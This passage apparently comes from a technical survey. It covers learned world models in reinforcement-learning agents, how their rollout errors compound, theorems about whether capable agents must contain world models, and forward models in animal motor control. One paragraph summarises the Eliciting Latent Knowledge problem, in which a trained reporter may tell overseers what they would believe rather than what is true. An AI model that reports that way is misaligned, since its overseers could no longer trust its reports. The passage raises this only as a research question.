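where rₖ is the real reward at step k, uₖ is the predicted one, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even when the actions came from the agent's own behaviour.

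The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. The model is trained on the agent's own games, which contain few examples of actions the agent avoids.

This limits planning, because a search is most useful when it finds actions better than the agent's usual ones. He et al. ran a search that weighted all actions equally instead of following the policy's suggestions, and used random rollouts instead of value estimates. In Cart Pole, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the true rules, and in Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. In a further test on Cart Pole, the policy's suggestions kept the search on sequences for which the model was more accurate. MuZero's ordinary search, which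 uses policy and value estimates, does improve its play, so the model can still help the agent even if it can't support a search without them.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with an extra head that turns a latent state back into a board or screen. The extra head could have changed what the model learned, but it had little overall effect on play, and *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) also found no qualitative change from a similar addition. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps but were blurred by step 20. In Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball blurred sooner, and the rollouts drifted badly once they were longer than the five steps used in training.

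The model sometimes simulated impossible positions. In one Gomoku search, it kept simulating moves after Black had won, which the rules forbid, and White also completed a row of five. The predicted value still favoured Black, so it preserved the information the agent needed about who had won. On average, such values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of a game.

The search also averages the values of many imagined positions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. But the averaging has limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when Guei and colleagues allowed thousands of simulations per move.

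### How a small error grows

A rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If the model makes a new error ε at every step, and the system multiplies existing errors by L per step, the total error follows

eₖ₊₁ = L eₖ + ε.

In an invented example, a pole stands exactly upright and nothing pushes it, so the real pole stays at 0 degrees. Any lean would grow by 30% per step, so L = 1.3. The model has learned these dynamics correctly, except that it adds 0.1 degrees of lean at every step.

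| Step of the rollout | Imagined lean, which is all error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10° |
| 2 | 0.23° |
| 4 | 0.62° |
| 6 | 1.28° |
| 8 | 2.39° |
| 10 | 4.26° |

Ten errors of 0.1 degrees would add up to only 1 degree if they didn't grow. In a system where errors halve at each step, the total would never exceed 0.2 degrees. Errors in the encoder grow the same way as errors in the transition function. If the encoder's estimate of the starting angle were off by 0.1 degrees, that error alone would grow to 1.4 degrees by step 10.

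An agent that replans after every move encodes a new observation each time and discards the accumulated error. If it looks four steps ahead, it never plans with an error above 0.62 degrees. This is one reason an agent can do well with a model that is useless for long rollouts.

### Readable states, wrong consequences

Probes can read the current state from these simulators. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested DIAMOND and another Atari simulator, IRIS. In Breakout, linear probes read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.81 in DIAMOND and 0.85 in IRIS, but read its height less accurately. They read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but a linear probe could also read both from the raw pixels, so neither counts as learned in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

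Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This is weak evidence that the simulator uses the ball's encoded position, because Zhang did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

A good readout of the present says little about the transition function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if its latent states preserve the full state of the environment and satisfy

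f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Here f gives the real next state after action a in state s, r encodes a real state as a latent one, and f̂ is the learned transition function. In the corridor example, encoding cell 2 and then simulating a step right must give the same latent state as actually stepping right and then encoding cell 3.

One study tested DreamerV3, the planning agent TD-MPC2, and LeWorldModel, which learns to predict latent states without reward, on simple tasks such as CartPole. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their rollouts soon diverged from the encodings of what really happened. When the models learned from images, the imagined pole angle diverged from the real one within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Nonlinear probes decoded positions well but velocities less accurately, and a small error in velocity shifts every later position.

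In a separate demonstration, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true CartPole simulator and added noise to its transitions. Rewards fell, but probes still decoded the state perfectly, so probe accuracy could not reveal that the transitions were wrong.

The main tests used random actions to cover many states, including some that the trained agents may rarely have visited. Given He and colleagues' results, we would expect the models to be somewhat less accurate in those states. The failures show that the models are not faithful in general, but they may be more accurate for the actions their agents choose.

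Planning also requires a model to predict how the outcomes of two actions would differ. *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that recorded data contain only what followed the action that someone took. If a hidden cause affects both the choice of action and the outcome, a model can attribute the outcome to the wrong variable and still predict the recordings well.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured such differences directly. She started a simulated running robot from the same state several times, varied its motor commands, and compared the real effect on its speed after five steps with the effect the model predicted. In three versions of LeWorldModel, a linear readout recovered the robot's current speed with an R² of about 0.6, but the R² for the predicted effects was between −6.3 and −3.4. A negative value means that predicting no effect would have been more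 accurate.

The latent states as a whole changed in roughly the right direction, but the part of the change that affected the speed readout was about twice as large as it should have been and almost unrelated to the real change in speed. A general measure of rollout accuracy could easily miss this error.

The exact scores may be unreliable because the readout measured even the real effects poorly, with an R² below 0.2. The failure was also less severe in some other tests. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, scored close to zero on the same robot, and two of three LeWorldModel versions predicted some of the effect on a different task. But every version did worse than the same readout applied to the real outcomes.

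Good reward predictions may not reveal the problem either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 and found that the largest model was among the best at predicting reward, but it made the biggest errors about the effects of actions and its task score collapsed. This shows that good reward predictions can occur alongside these failures, but five related models on a single task can't show how often that happens.

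### Weak simulators behind strong Pong players

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested whether an agent's simulator is good enough to train a new policy. They trained five agents that learn partly from games generated by their simulators, then froze the simulators. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each simulator, without access to the real game. The table gives average scores in real Pong, which range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best).

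| Simulator | Original agent | New policy trained only in the frozen simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The researchers repeated the comparison on 26 Atari games with every simulator except DIAMOND. For each simulator, the new policies did worse than the original agents in at least 22 games.

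When a controller trained elsewhere played the generated games, balls vanished or reversed for no reason, and paddles did not respond to commands. The games looked consistent under the agents' own policies, so a researcher who tested each simulator only with its own agent would have missed these faults.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the simulators mainly give the policy extra practice at behavior close to what it already does, while new real games keep correcting the simulators. They tested this by freezing the simulators partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent trend, so the explanation covers only part of the gap. The main comparison also relies on one training run per agent.

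Another cause may be that the ball is too small to matter much in the training objective. When Lu and colleagues gave errors around the ball extra weight, policies trained on the generated images gained about 6 to 12 points in four of the five simulators, though they still scored far below 21.

### Whether an edit lasts

Researchers judged edits to Othello-GPT by its next prediction. An edit to a simulator should also change the steps that follow. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) counts a single edit as effective only if the model then follows the intended alternative course on its own for 12 steps.

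In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the immediate and lasting effects of correcting one activation in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, on three tasks each. They let the simulator run for four steps, replaced one activation with the one computed from the real observation at that moment, then let the simulator continue on its own for eight more steps.

In one example from the platform game CoinRun, the correction raised STORM's accuracy at predicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction. On average, the corrections improved later predictions in all nine combinations of simulator and task, so the rollouts depend on the edited activations. In five of the nine, the benefit shrank as the rollout continued.

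Yao and colleagues also tried ten methods that estimate the correction without the real observation. One uses linear probes to calculate the change in activations that would produce the desired readout. For DIAMOND in Crafter, a survival game, this method improved accuracy by 0.9 percentage points immediately and 0.2 points over the next eight steps, while the correction from the real observation improved it by 15.2 and 10.8 points. A large and lasting correction to the activations was therefore possible, but the probe method did not find it. The other methods were also inconsistent. Of the 90 combinations of method, simulator and task, 25 helped on validation data but did harm on new data.

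To find what carries an edit forward, the researchers reset one component to its unedited value after one step. In DIAMOND, resetting the newest frame removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, they had edited the sampled part of the latent state. Resetting that part left most of the effect in place, but resetting the recurrent memory removed it, because the edit had passed into the memory at the next step and persisted there. In STORM, both the latest latent state and the stored history contributed to the later effect.

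Yao and colleagues trained one editing method to improve the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction itself, which helped somewhat. The new version beat the original in three of nine cases at the moment of the edit, but in six of nine at steps 17 to 24.

### Looking for simulators that nobody built

A hidden simulator may be accurate only for the states and actions that its network usually encounters. Errors on random moves would show that the simulator is unreliable for those moves, but wouldn't rule out that the network has one. For example, the Sokoban agent's routes guided its moves on ordinary boards but faded on boards larger than those in its training.

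The simulator may also leave out details that researchers expect to find. The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone and, like MuZero, was not trained to keep details that did not affect its score. Finding no complete future boards in its memory is therefore only weak evidence against simulation, because it could represent the consequences of a push in a more compressed form.

Positive evidence has to come from the rollout itself. Changing an early step should change the later ones. If it doesn't, the edit may have missed the component that carries the state forward. An edit to DreamerV3's sampled part, for example, can miss it at later steps. Yao and colleagues knew the architecture and still often failed to make edits that lasted, so a failed edit in a network without a known simulator is hard to interpret.

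A network can benefit from simulation during training without simulating anything when it acts, as Dreamer's policy does. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well when it chose moves using only its policy, and suggested that the policy had gained the benefits of search during training. Farsighted moves from such a policy don't show that it is looking ahead when it chooses them, so the evidence for look-ahead in Leela had to come from its activations.

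## Proofs that capable agents must contain a world model

A failed search for a hidden simulator is hard to interpret, so a proof that every capable agent must contain one would help. Several researchers have tried to prove this from an agent's success, without examining its activations. Their theorems use different definitions of success and of a model, and the best-known theorem is the weakest.

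### Good regulators

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system. An event s and a response r together determine an outcome z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimizing their entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

If a regulator responds to the same event sometimes with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and the two lead to different outcomes, it is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by using the response with the more common outcome more often. All of an optimal regulator's responses to one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them and remain optimal. The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, so its responses are a function h of the system's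 events.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and infer that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But they proved only that the response follows from the event by a fixed rule. In the corridor, the table of sixteen stored answers meets this condition because it gives the same move for every list that ends in the same cell. A regulator that responds to every event in the same way also meets it if that response happens to be optimal. Low entropy doesn't require good outcomes, since a heating system that lets a room fall to exactly the same freezing temperature every night makes the outcome perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they consider those regulators unnecessarily complex.

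Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. According to Wentworth, an optimal regulator does have to build an internal model if it must compress its observations before it knows exactly what it will need them for. If our robot can keep only one number from its list of steps, and learns afterwards which cell it has to reach, it does best to keep the number of its current cell.

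*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl et al., 2025) offers another way to defend the claim that every good regulator must model its environment. It shows that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. This result covers many more agents, but the beliefs are part of the observer's description and need not match anything a probe could find.

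### Controllers that copy a disturbance

In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976), Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham studied linear feedback controllers that must completely remove a lasting error, even if the controlled machine changes slightly. They proved that such a controller has to contain a copy of the dynamics of whatever produces the disturbance.

For example, a car on cruise control that starts up a long, even hill needs some extra throttle, d, to hold its speed. If the controller sets the extra throttle u in proportion to the shortfall in speed e, so that u = ke, it supplies d only when e = d/k, and the car stays slightly too slow. If it instead sets u in proportion to the shortfall accumulated over time, u settles at d with no shortfall left. With no shortfall to add, the accumulated total stays constant, like the slope of the hill, so it copies the dynamics of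 the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a sine wave, the controller needs an internal oscillator of the same frequency.

This copy is a real part of the controller, and it keeps running when the error is zero. But it models only how the disturbance changes, not the car or the effects of the throttle. A controller that is allowed to leave a small error doesn't need the copy.

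### Reading a probability from a choice

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to prove that a general agent needs a transition model, contrary to Rodney Brooks's proposal that agents can do without internal models. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change.

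A goal consists of sub-goals, such as being in a certain state at the next step or eventually. The agent must complete them in order, and their number is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The agent's policy takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ is defined relative to the best possible policy, so that for every goal of depth up to n,

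P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success)).

If δ is 0.05 and the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 57% of the time.

Richens and colleagues find each transition probability by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose the corridor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 2 reaches cell 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. A researcher gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

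- Start with a step left. Then try the step from cell 2 ten times, returning to cell 2 after each try, and reach cell 3 *at most* k times.
- Start with a step right. Then make the same ten tries and reach cell 3 *more than* k times.

The first move commits the robot to one alternative. With k = 6, the first alternative has a 35% chance of success and the second 65%, so a good agent steps right first. With k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it steps left first. From this change at seven out of ten, the researcher can infer that the probability is close to 0.7. The researcher needs only the first move for each value of k, so the robot never has to make the ten tries. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model.

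An imperfect agent can sometimes pick the worse alternative, but only if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. It may therefore change over slightly too early or too late. In N tries, the number of successes has a mean of NP and a standard deviation of √(NP(1−P)), and the change must come within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by N gives the error in the estimated probability, P̂. Since N tries need a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, the result is

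|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.23 at n = 11, 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.02 at n = 1001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the bound at n = 1001 is 0.07, about the same as with δ = 0.05 at n = 101. The bound is less useful for rare events. If P = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the bound at n = 1001 is about 0.0015, which is larger than P itself. A very capable agent could therefore act as if an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts never happens.

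### Why one goal or one step is not enough

A policy for a single goal reveals much less. For example, the best moves for reaching the charger are the same whether the robot's steps succeed 60% or 90% of the time. With 20 states and five actions, a fixed choice of action for each state contains at most about 46 bits, far too few to specify hundreds of probabilities precisely. The theorem works because the researcher can observe the agent's choices for many different goals.

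Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not reveal any transition probability, even if it is optimal. Such an agent has to know which action makes an outcome most likely, but not how likely that is. Its choices can't rule out any value for any single probability, because if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. The choices still support comparisons, such as that a step right is at least as likely as a step left to reach cell 3. An agent that doesn't need a world model may also form one anyway. Othello-GPT encodes the board, although it was trained only to predict the next move.

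### Recovering a model that was already there

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps in the environment. They then used a simpler version of their procedure to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error.

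| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents gained experience and as the goals got deeper. Accuracy improved little beyond a depth of about 100, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own knowledge.

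However, all these agents had a built-in model of the environment and used it to calculate their choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model without looking inside the agent, even when the agent is far from perfect. It is not evidence that a model-free agent would have one.

The theorem does cover model-free agents, but it makes a very strong assumption about what they can do. An agent that chooses well in every such bet has in effect answered, for every k, whether the event will happen more than k times in N tries, so it is not surprising that its answers contain the event's probability. It is less certain that an agent we would call general in practice would be good at these particular goals. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of goals and that many other sets would probably work.

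### Simpler bets, random choices and hidden states

Later work supports that reply. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses goals that give the agent only two sequences to choose from, a run of successes or a run of failures. In the original version, "at most six successes in ten tries" covers 848 sequences. In the slippery corridor, an optimal agent would rather aim for three successes than one failure, which shows that p³ ≥ 1 − p, so p is at least 0.68. It would also rather aim for one failure than four successes, so p is at most 0.72. With these goals the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n.

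The original proof assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first move, and then does as well as it can, always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing. When δ is below one half, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the gap between the two is large enough. In the example with P = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and n = 1001, the extension raises the error limit from about 0.02 to 0.03.

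Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at goals defined by the real states. It doesn't explain how the agent learned to do so, and an agent to which every state looks the same could never find out how its actions work. In these goals, only the first move requires knowledge. After that, the agent can move at random until it happens to complete the sub-goals, perhaps without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its observations would not need to know the hidden world.

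In another 2026 paper, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead recover a model of what the agent will observe next, which is a more natural thing for an agent with a limited view to have learned. They assume that a researcher can question the agent repeatedly by resetting the environment and recreating the same history, at least approximately.

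### From the policy to the network

Richens and colleagues infer that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations determine the policy. This is true only in a weak sense. Their procedure runs the agent many times, and each run shows only which of two first moves the agent makes. A network could store a separate answer for every bet. A researcher would then recover the probability 0.7 from these answers, even though no activation encoded it in any run. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's stricter definition requires that a simple function can read the world model from the activations at one layer.

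Levine makes a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that adapt when parts of their environment change. In Levine's illustration, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. A researcher varies how often the factor is present and notes when the agent switches treatments. These switches reveal how effective each treatment is according to the model implied by the agent's choices. But Levine says this doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents the implied model internally. The same applies to the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning.

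There is good reason to expect a trained network to contain more than a table of answers. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, and that even the number of goals with two alternatives grows exponentially. No real network could store a separate answer for each goal, and calculating the answers from shared estimates of the probabilities would take much less space. Wentworth's argument about compression supports the same expectation. But the theorem doesn't limit the agent's size, so this expectation is plausible for trained networks but not part of the proof. Even shared estimates would not have to form a simulator. Dreamer's policy, for example, learned from imagined rollouts but acts without running any.

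Richens and colleagues list several advantages of their method over interpretability. It needs no access to the weights, the same procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, and it recovers the effects of actions as well as the states. It also doesn't require training a probe on labelled examples, which can make it unclear whether the model is in the network or the probe. Whatever the procedure recovers must have affected the agent's choices, whereas a probe could find information that the network doesn't use, as in Network B.

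The procedure's main disadvantage is that it can underestimate what an agent knows. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly might fail at the goals, and a probe might then find knowledge that the agent's choices don't reveal. The procedure also requires the researcher to know the agent's goal because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour otherwise fits many combinations of goal and model.

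They also argue that evidence from interventions risks being circular, because an agent that responds consistently to changes in its encoded world must already have a causal model. This would be a problem if researchers had assumed a consistent response, but in the experiments on Othello-GPT and language models they tested for one, and some networks didn't show it.

None of the trained networks in those experiments meets the theorem's conditions. Othello-GPT predicts moves, the Sokoban agent and Leela each pursue one fixed goal, and the taxi network can be given a destination but not a bet about its turns as a goal. The error bound is zero in worlds like Sokoban, where each transition has a probability of 0 or 1. Researchers could therefore recover the rules exactly from an agent that could take on the full range of goals, but the theorem can't replace experiments on the agents they have.

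### Whether the model would be in human terms

The procedure returns a model in the researcher's terms because the researcher names the states when setting the goals, but a network's internal model may use different variables. John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that translate into each other. A hidden variable is natural if it accounts for everything that the parts of the data have in common, and if it can still be worked out when any one part is missing. For example, the bias of a coin tossed a thousand times is approximately natural. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, and any 999 of them are almost as good as all thousand for estimating it. If two models each have a natural variable for the same data, each variable approximately determines the other. This gives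 some reason to hope that networks and people will share certain concepts, but the translation may not be simple enough for a linear probe to find. Many useful variables also fail the conditions. A disc's colour in one game of Othello, for example, may depend on a single move that can't be inferred from the rest of the record.

Even if a translation exists, researchers have to be able to recognise it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its designers train a second component, the reporter, to read the AI's activations and answer whether the diamond is still there. But people supply the training answers, and they can be fooled, for instance by a thief who puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. A reporter that predicts what people would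 believe after watching the video will do as well in training as one that reports where the diamond is. Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting a world model could help when an agent knows more than its supervisor. But to use their procedure here, the supervisor would have to set a goal such as "the diamond is in the vault", and the agent would have to interpret that goal as referring to the diamond rather than its image on the screen.

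## How animals predict the effects of their own movements

One reason physiologists look for internal models in animals is that signals take time to travel along nerves, so an animal always receives information about where its limbs were a moment ago. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* gives nerve delays in walking reflexes that range from 10 milliseconds in a shrew to 100 milliseconds in an elephant. According to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, the full delay between sensation and movement can be 50 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the sense and the situation.

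### Controlling a hand with late information

Suppose a hand moves at 1 metre per second towards a cup 30 centimetres away, and sensory signals arrive 100 milliseconds late. When the brain receives the signal that the hand has moved 20 centimetres, the hand has moved another 10 centimetres (1 m/s × 0.1 s) and reached the cup. A brain that relied only on the late signal would keep pushing until the hand was 10 centimetres past the cup. It would then pull the hand back too far for the same reason, and the hand would swing back and forth.

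Prediction could solve this problem. When the brain sends a motor command to the muscles, it can also send a copy of the command, called an *efference copy*, to a *forward model*. This circuit uses the copy and the present state of the body to predict the body's next state, or the sensation that should follow. It is therefore a transition model of the body, unlike the copy of an outside disturbance that the internal model principle requires. In the example, the forward model would start from the 20 centimetres that the senses indicate, add the 10 centimetres that the latest commands should have produced, and estimate that the hand is at the cup.

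An *inverse model* does the reverse: it takes the present state and the desired one, and returns a command that should lead from one to the other. *Internal models* (Wolpert et al., 1998) explains why inverse models are hard to learn. If the hand lands 2 centimetres to the left of the cup, the brain gets visual or tactile information about the error, but this doesn't specify how each muscle command should have differed. A forward model can help because it relates commands to their results, which lets the brain work out which change would have reduced the error.

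The forward model will also make mistakes, so the brain needs to correct its predictions when sensory signals arrive. A simple rule is

x̂ = x̂ₚ + K(y − ŷ),

where x̂ₚ is the predicted state, y is the sensation that arrives and ŷ is the sensation the model predicted for the same moment. The difference y − ŷ is the prediction error, and the gain K determines how much of it to apply. Suppose the late signal puts the hand at 18 centimetres when the model had predicted 20 for that moment. With K = 0.25, the estimate of the hand's present position moves back by half a centimetre, from 30 to 29.5. A Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering, chooses K according to how reliable the prediction and the senses are.

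Monkeys compensate for such delays. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* describes an experiment in which two monkeys steered a cursor with their recorded brain activity. Activity related to a new target appeared 100 milliseconds after the target in one monkey and 133 milliseconds after it in the other. The monkeys' commands best fitted the cursor's present position. If the monkeys had aimed from where they last saw the cursor, the commands would have best fitted its position 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier. This shows that the monkeys predicted the cursor's position, but this result alone doesn't show whether they used copies of their commands or extended the path they had seen.

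### A fish that cancels its own signal

*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the efference copy in 1950 to explain a reflex in flies. A fly turns right when its surroundings move right, which keeps the image on its eyes steady. The image also moves right when the fly itself turns left, but the fly doesn't then turn back. To test whether the reflex switches off during voluntary movement, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the image's motion. Once the fly began to turn, it kept circling, so the reflex was still working. They concluded that the fly normally subtracts the image motion it expects its own movement to cause. With the head reversed, the subtraction makes the apparent motion larger.

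Researchers later found a circuit that learns this kind of subtraction in mormyrids, African fish that emit brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. One of the fish's electric senses detects the weak fields around prey such as insects and worms. The fish's own pulse is much stronger and disturbs the receptors for this sense for about 100 milliseconds according to Fukutomi and Carlson, or about 200 according to *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*. If the brain blocked all signals from these receptors for that long, the fish could miss its prey. Subtracting only the expected disturbance would leave the prey's signal intact.

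Curtis Bell tested this in fish paralysed with curare. The drug silenced their electric organs, but he could still record each command to emit a pulse. He delivered an artificial pulse with each command and recorded from neurons in the electrosensory lobe, which receives signals from the receptors. The neurons responded strongly at first, but their response became much weaker over several minutes. When Bell then stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, which had not affected them before the training. The response looked like an upside-down version of their original response to the pulse. This "negative image" gradually faded when no more pulses came.

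The argument depends on the paralysis. When an animal moves freely, its sensory processing could change because of a copy of the command or because of sensations the movement itself causes. Bell's paralyzed fish produced no pulse of their own, so a response to the command alone had to come from a signal inside the brain.

The circuit resembles the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. The circuit's main cells combine signals from the receptors with signals about the command, which arrive through thin parallel fibres. The command signal is brief, but relay cells spread it out so that different fibres are active at different times after the command. The connection between a fibre and a main cell weakens if the fibre is active just before the cell fires a certain kind of spike, and strengthens if the fibre is active just after it. Fibres that are active when the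 cell usually fires too much therefore excite it less and less, until the expected response has largely disappeared.

The table illustrates the result with invented numbers, which measure activity above or below its normal level.

| Time after the command | Response to the first pulses | Learned contribution of the command | Response after learning | Response when the pulses stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
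| 20 ms | +8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 60 ms | −4 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 100 ms | +2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If a worm now adds 1 to the activity at 60 milliseconds, the cell's response is +1 instead of the −3 it would have been before learning.

Researchers understand this case better than any other in this section, and have identified the cells, the connections and the learning rule. But the circuit's task is simple, because the fish's command always triggers the same kind of pulse. The circuit can learn one expected pattern of sensation and adjust it when conditions change. It doesn't have to predict how different commands would move a body from different positions. Someone who thinks a forward model must do this could describe the negative image as a learned association between one command and one sensation.

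Similar circuits exist in other animals, though the evidence for an efference copy is sometimes weaker. In mice, neurons in an early hearing centre learn to respond less to sounds that regularly accompany licking. Fukutomi and Carlson caution that sensations from licking could produce this effect without a copy of the motor command.

Eye movements in monkeys provide evidence that predictions vary with the command. Neurons in one part of the parietal cortex respond to stimuli in a particular region of space, normally about 70 milliseconds after a stimulus appears there. When an eye movement was about to bring a stimulus into that region, the neurons began to respond 80 milliseconds before the eye moved. A frontal area shows a similar shift, which weakened when researchers interrupted a pathway that carries information about the direction and size of the coming eye movement, showing that the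 shift depends on the copied command.

### Estimating the position of an unseen hand

Human reaching requires a richer model than the fish's pulse does, because the same command can have different effects depending on the arm's position and speed. *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1995) describes an experiment in which eight men each made 300 arm movements. Before each one, they saw their arm for two seconds. The light then went out, and they moved one hand slowly to the left or right until they heard a tone. Motors sometimes pushed the hand along and sometimes resisted it. Finally, the men used a trackball in the other hand to move a cursor to where they thought the thumb of the hand they had moved was.

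Participants generally overestimated how far their hand had moved. The average error rose to 0.9 centimetres after about one second of movement and then slowly fell. The spread of their estimates also grew during the first second, but then levelled off at a standard deviation of about 1.4 centimetres. A helping force increased the average error and a resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the spread.

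Wolpert and colleagues compared this pattern with three ways to estimate the hand's position:

- A brain that used only its motor commands would add up their expected effects. Any bias in these expectations would accumulate, so both the average error and the spread would keep growing.
- A brain that used only sensations from the arm would not produce the observed effects of the helping and resisting forces on the average error.
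- A brain that combined a forward model with sensory correction could produce the rise and the later fall. At first it would rely on the forward model, because it had just seen the arm. As the prediction became less certain, it would give the senses more weight, and they would limit the accumulated error.

A Kalman filter of the third kind reproduced the results. The researchers therefore inferred a forward model from the pattern of errors, without recording from the brain or locating a circuit. The fit is good evidence against the two simple alternatives, but it doesn't single out this model. Wolpert and colleagues chose several parameters by trial and error to match the general shape of the data. They also built in the tendency to overestimate distance by making the forward model exaggerate the effect of force. The version in Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan's *Forward dynamic models in human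 motor control* treats the force of the arm's muscles as 1.4 times as effective as it really is.

The outside forces also make the results harder to interpret. The simulated forward model receives the force from both the muscles and the motors, but a copy of the command to the muscles contains no information about the motors. The motors' force varied at random between trials, so the men would have had to sense it. A more elaborate estimate based on the senses might therefore explain some of the same effects. The simulation supports the idea that people combine prediction with sensation, but it includes no sensory delay, so it doesn't test whether they use prediction to overcome late feedback.

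Wolpert and colleagues suggested a more direct test with patients. In patients without sensations from the arm, both the average error and the spread should keep growing, whereas those without the forward model should underestimate how far they had moved. Damage to the cerebellum, a proposed site of the forward model, might cause this underestimate. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* cites brain imaging as evidence for this location, but *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, still describes the brain's forward model as a hypothesis.

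### Keeping time without moving

During a natural movement, the brain issues commands, predicts their effects and corrects its estimates all at once. In *Regulation of cortical dynamics by internal models*, Jazayeri (2017) says this is why direct evidence of forward and inverse models "remains elusive". His group at MIT designed a task called 1-2-3-Go to separate these functions in time.

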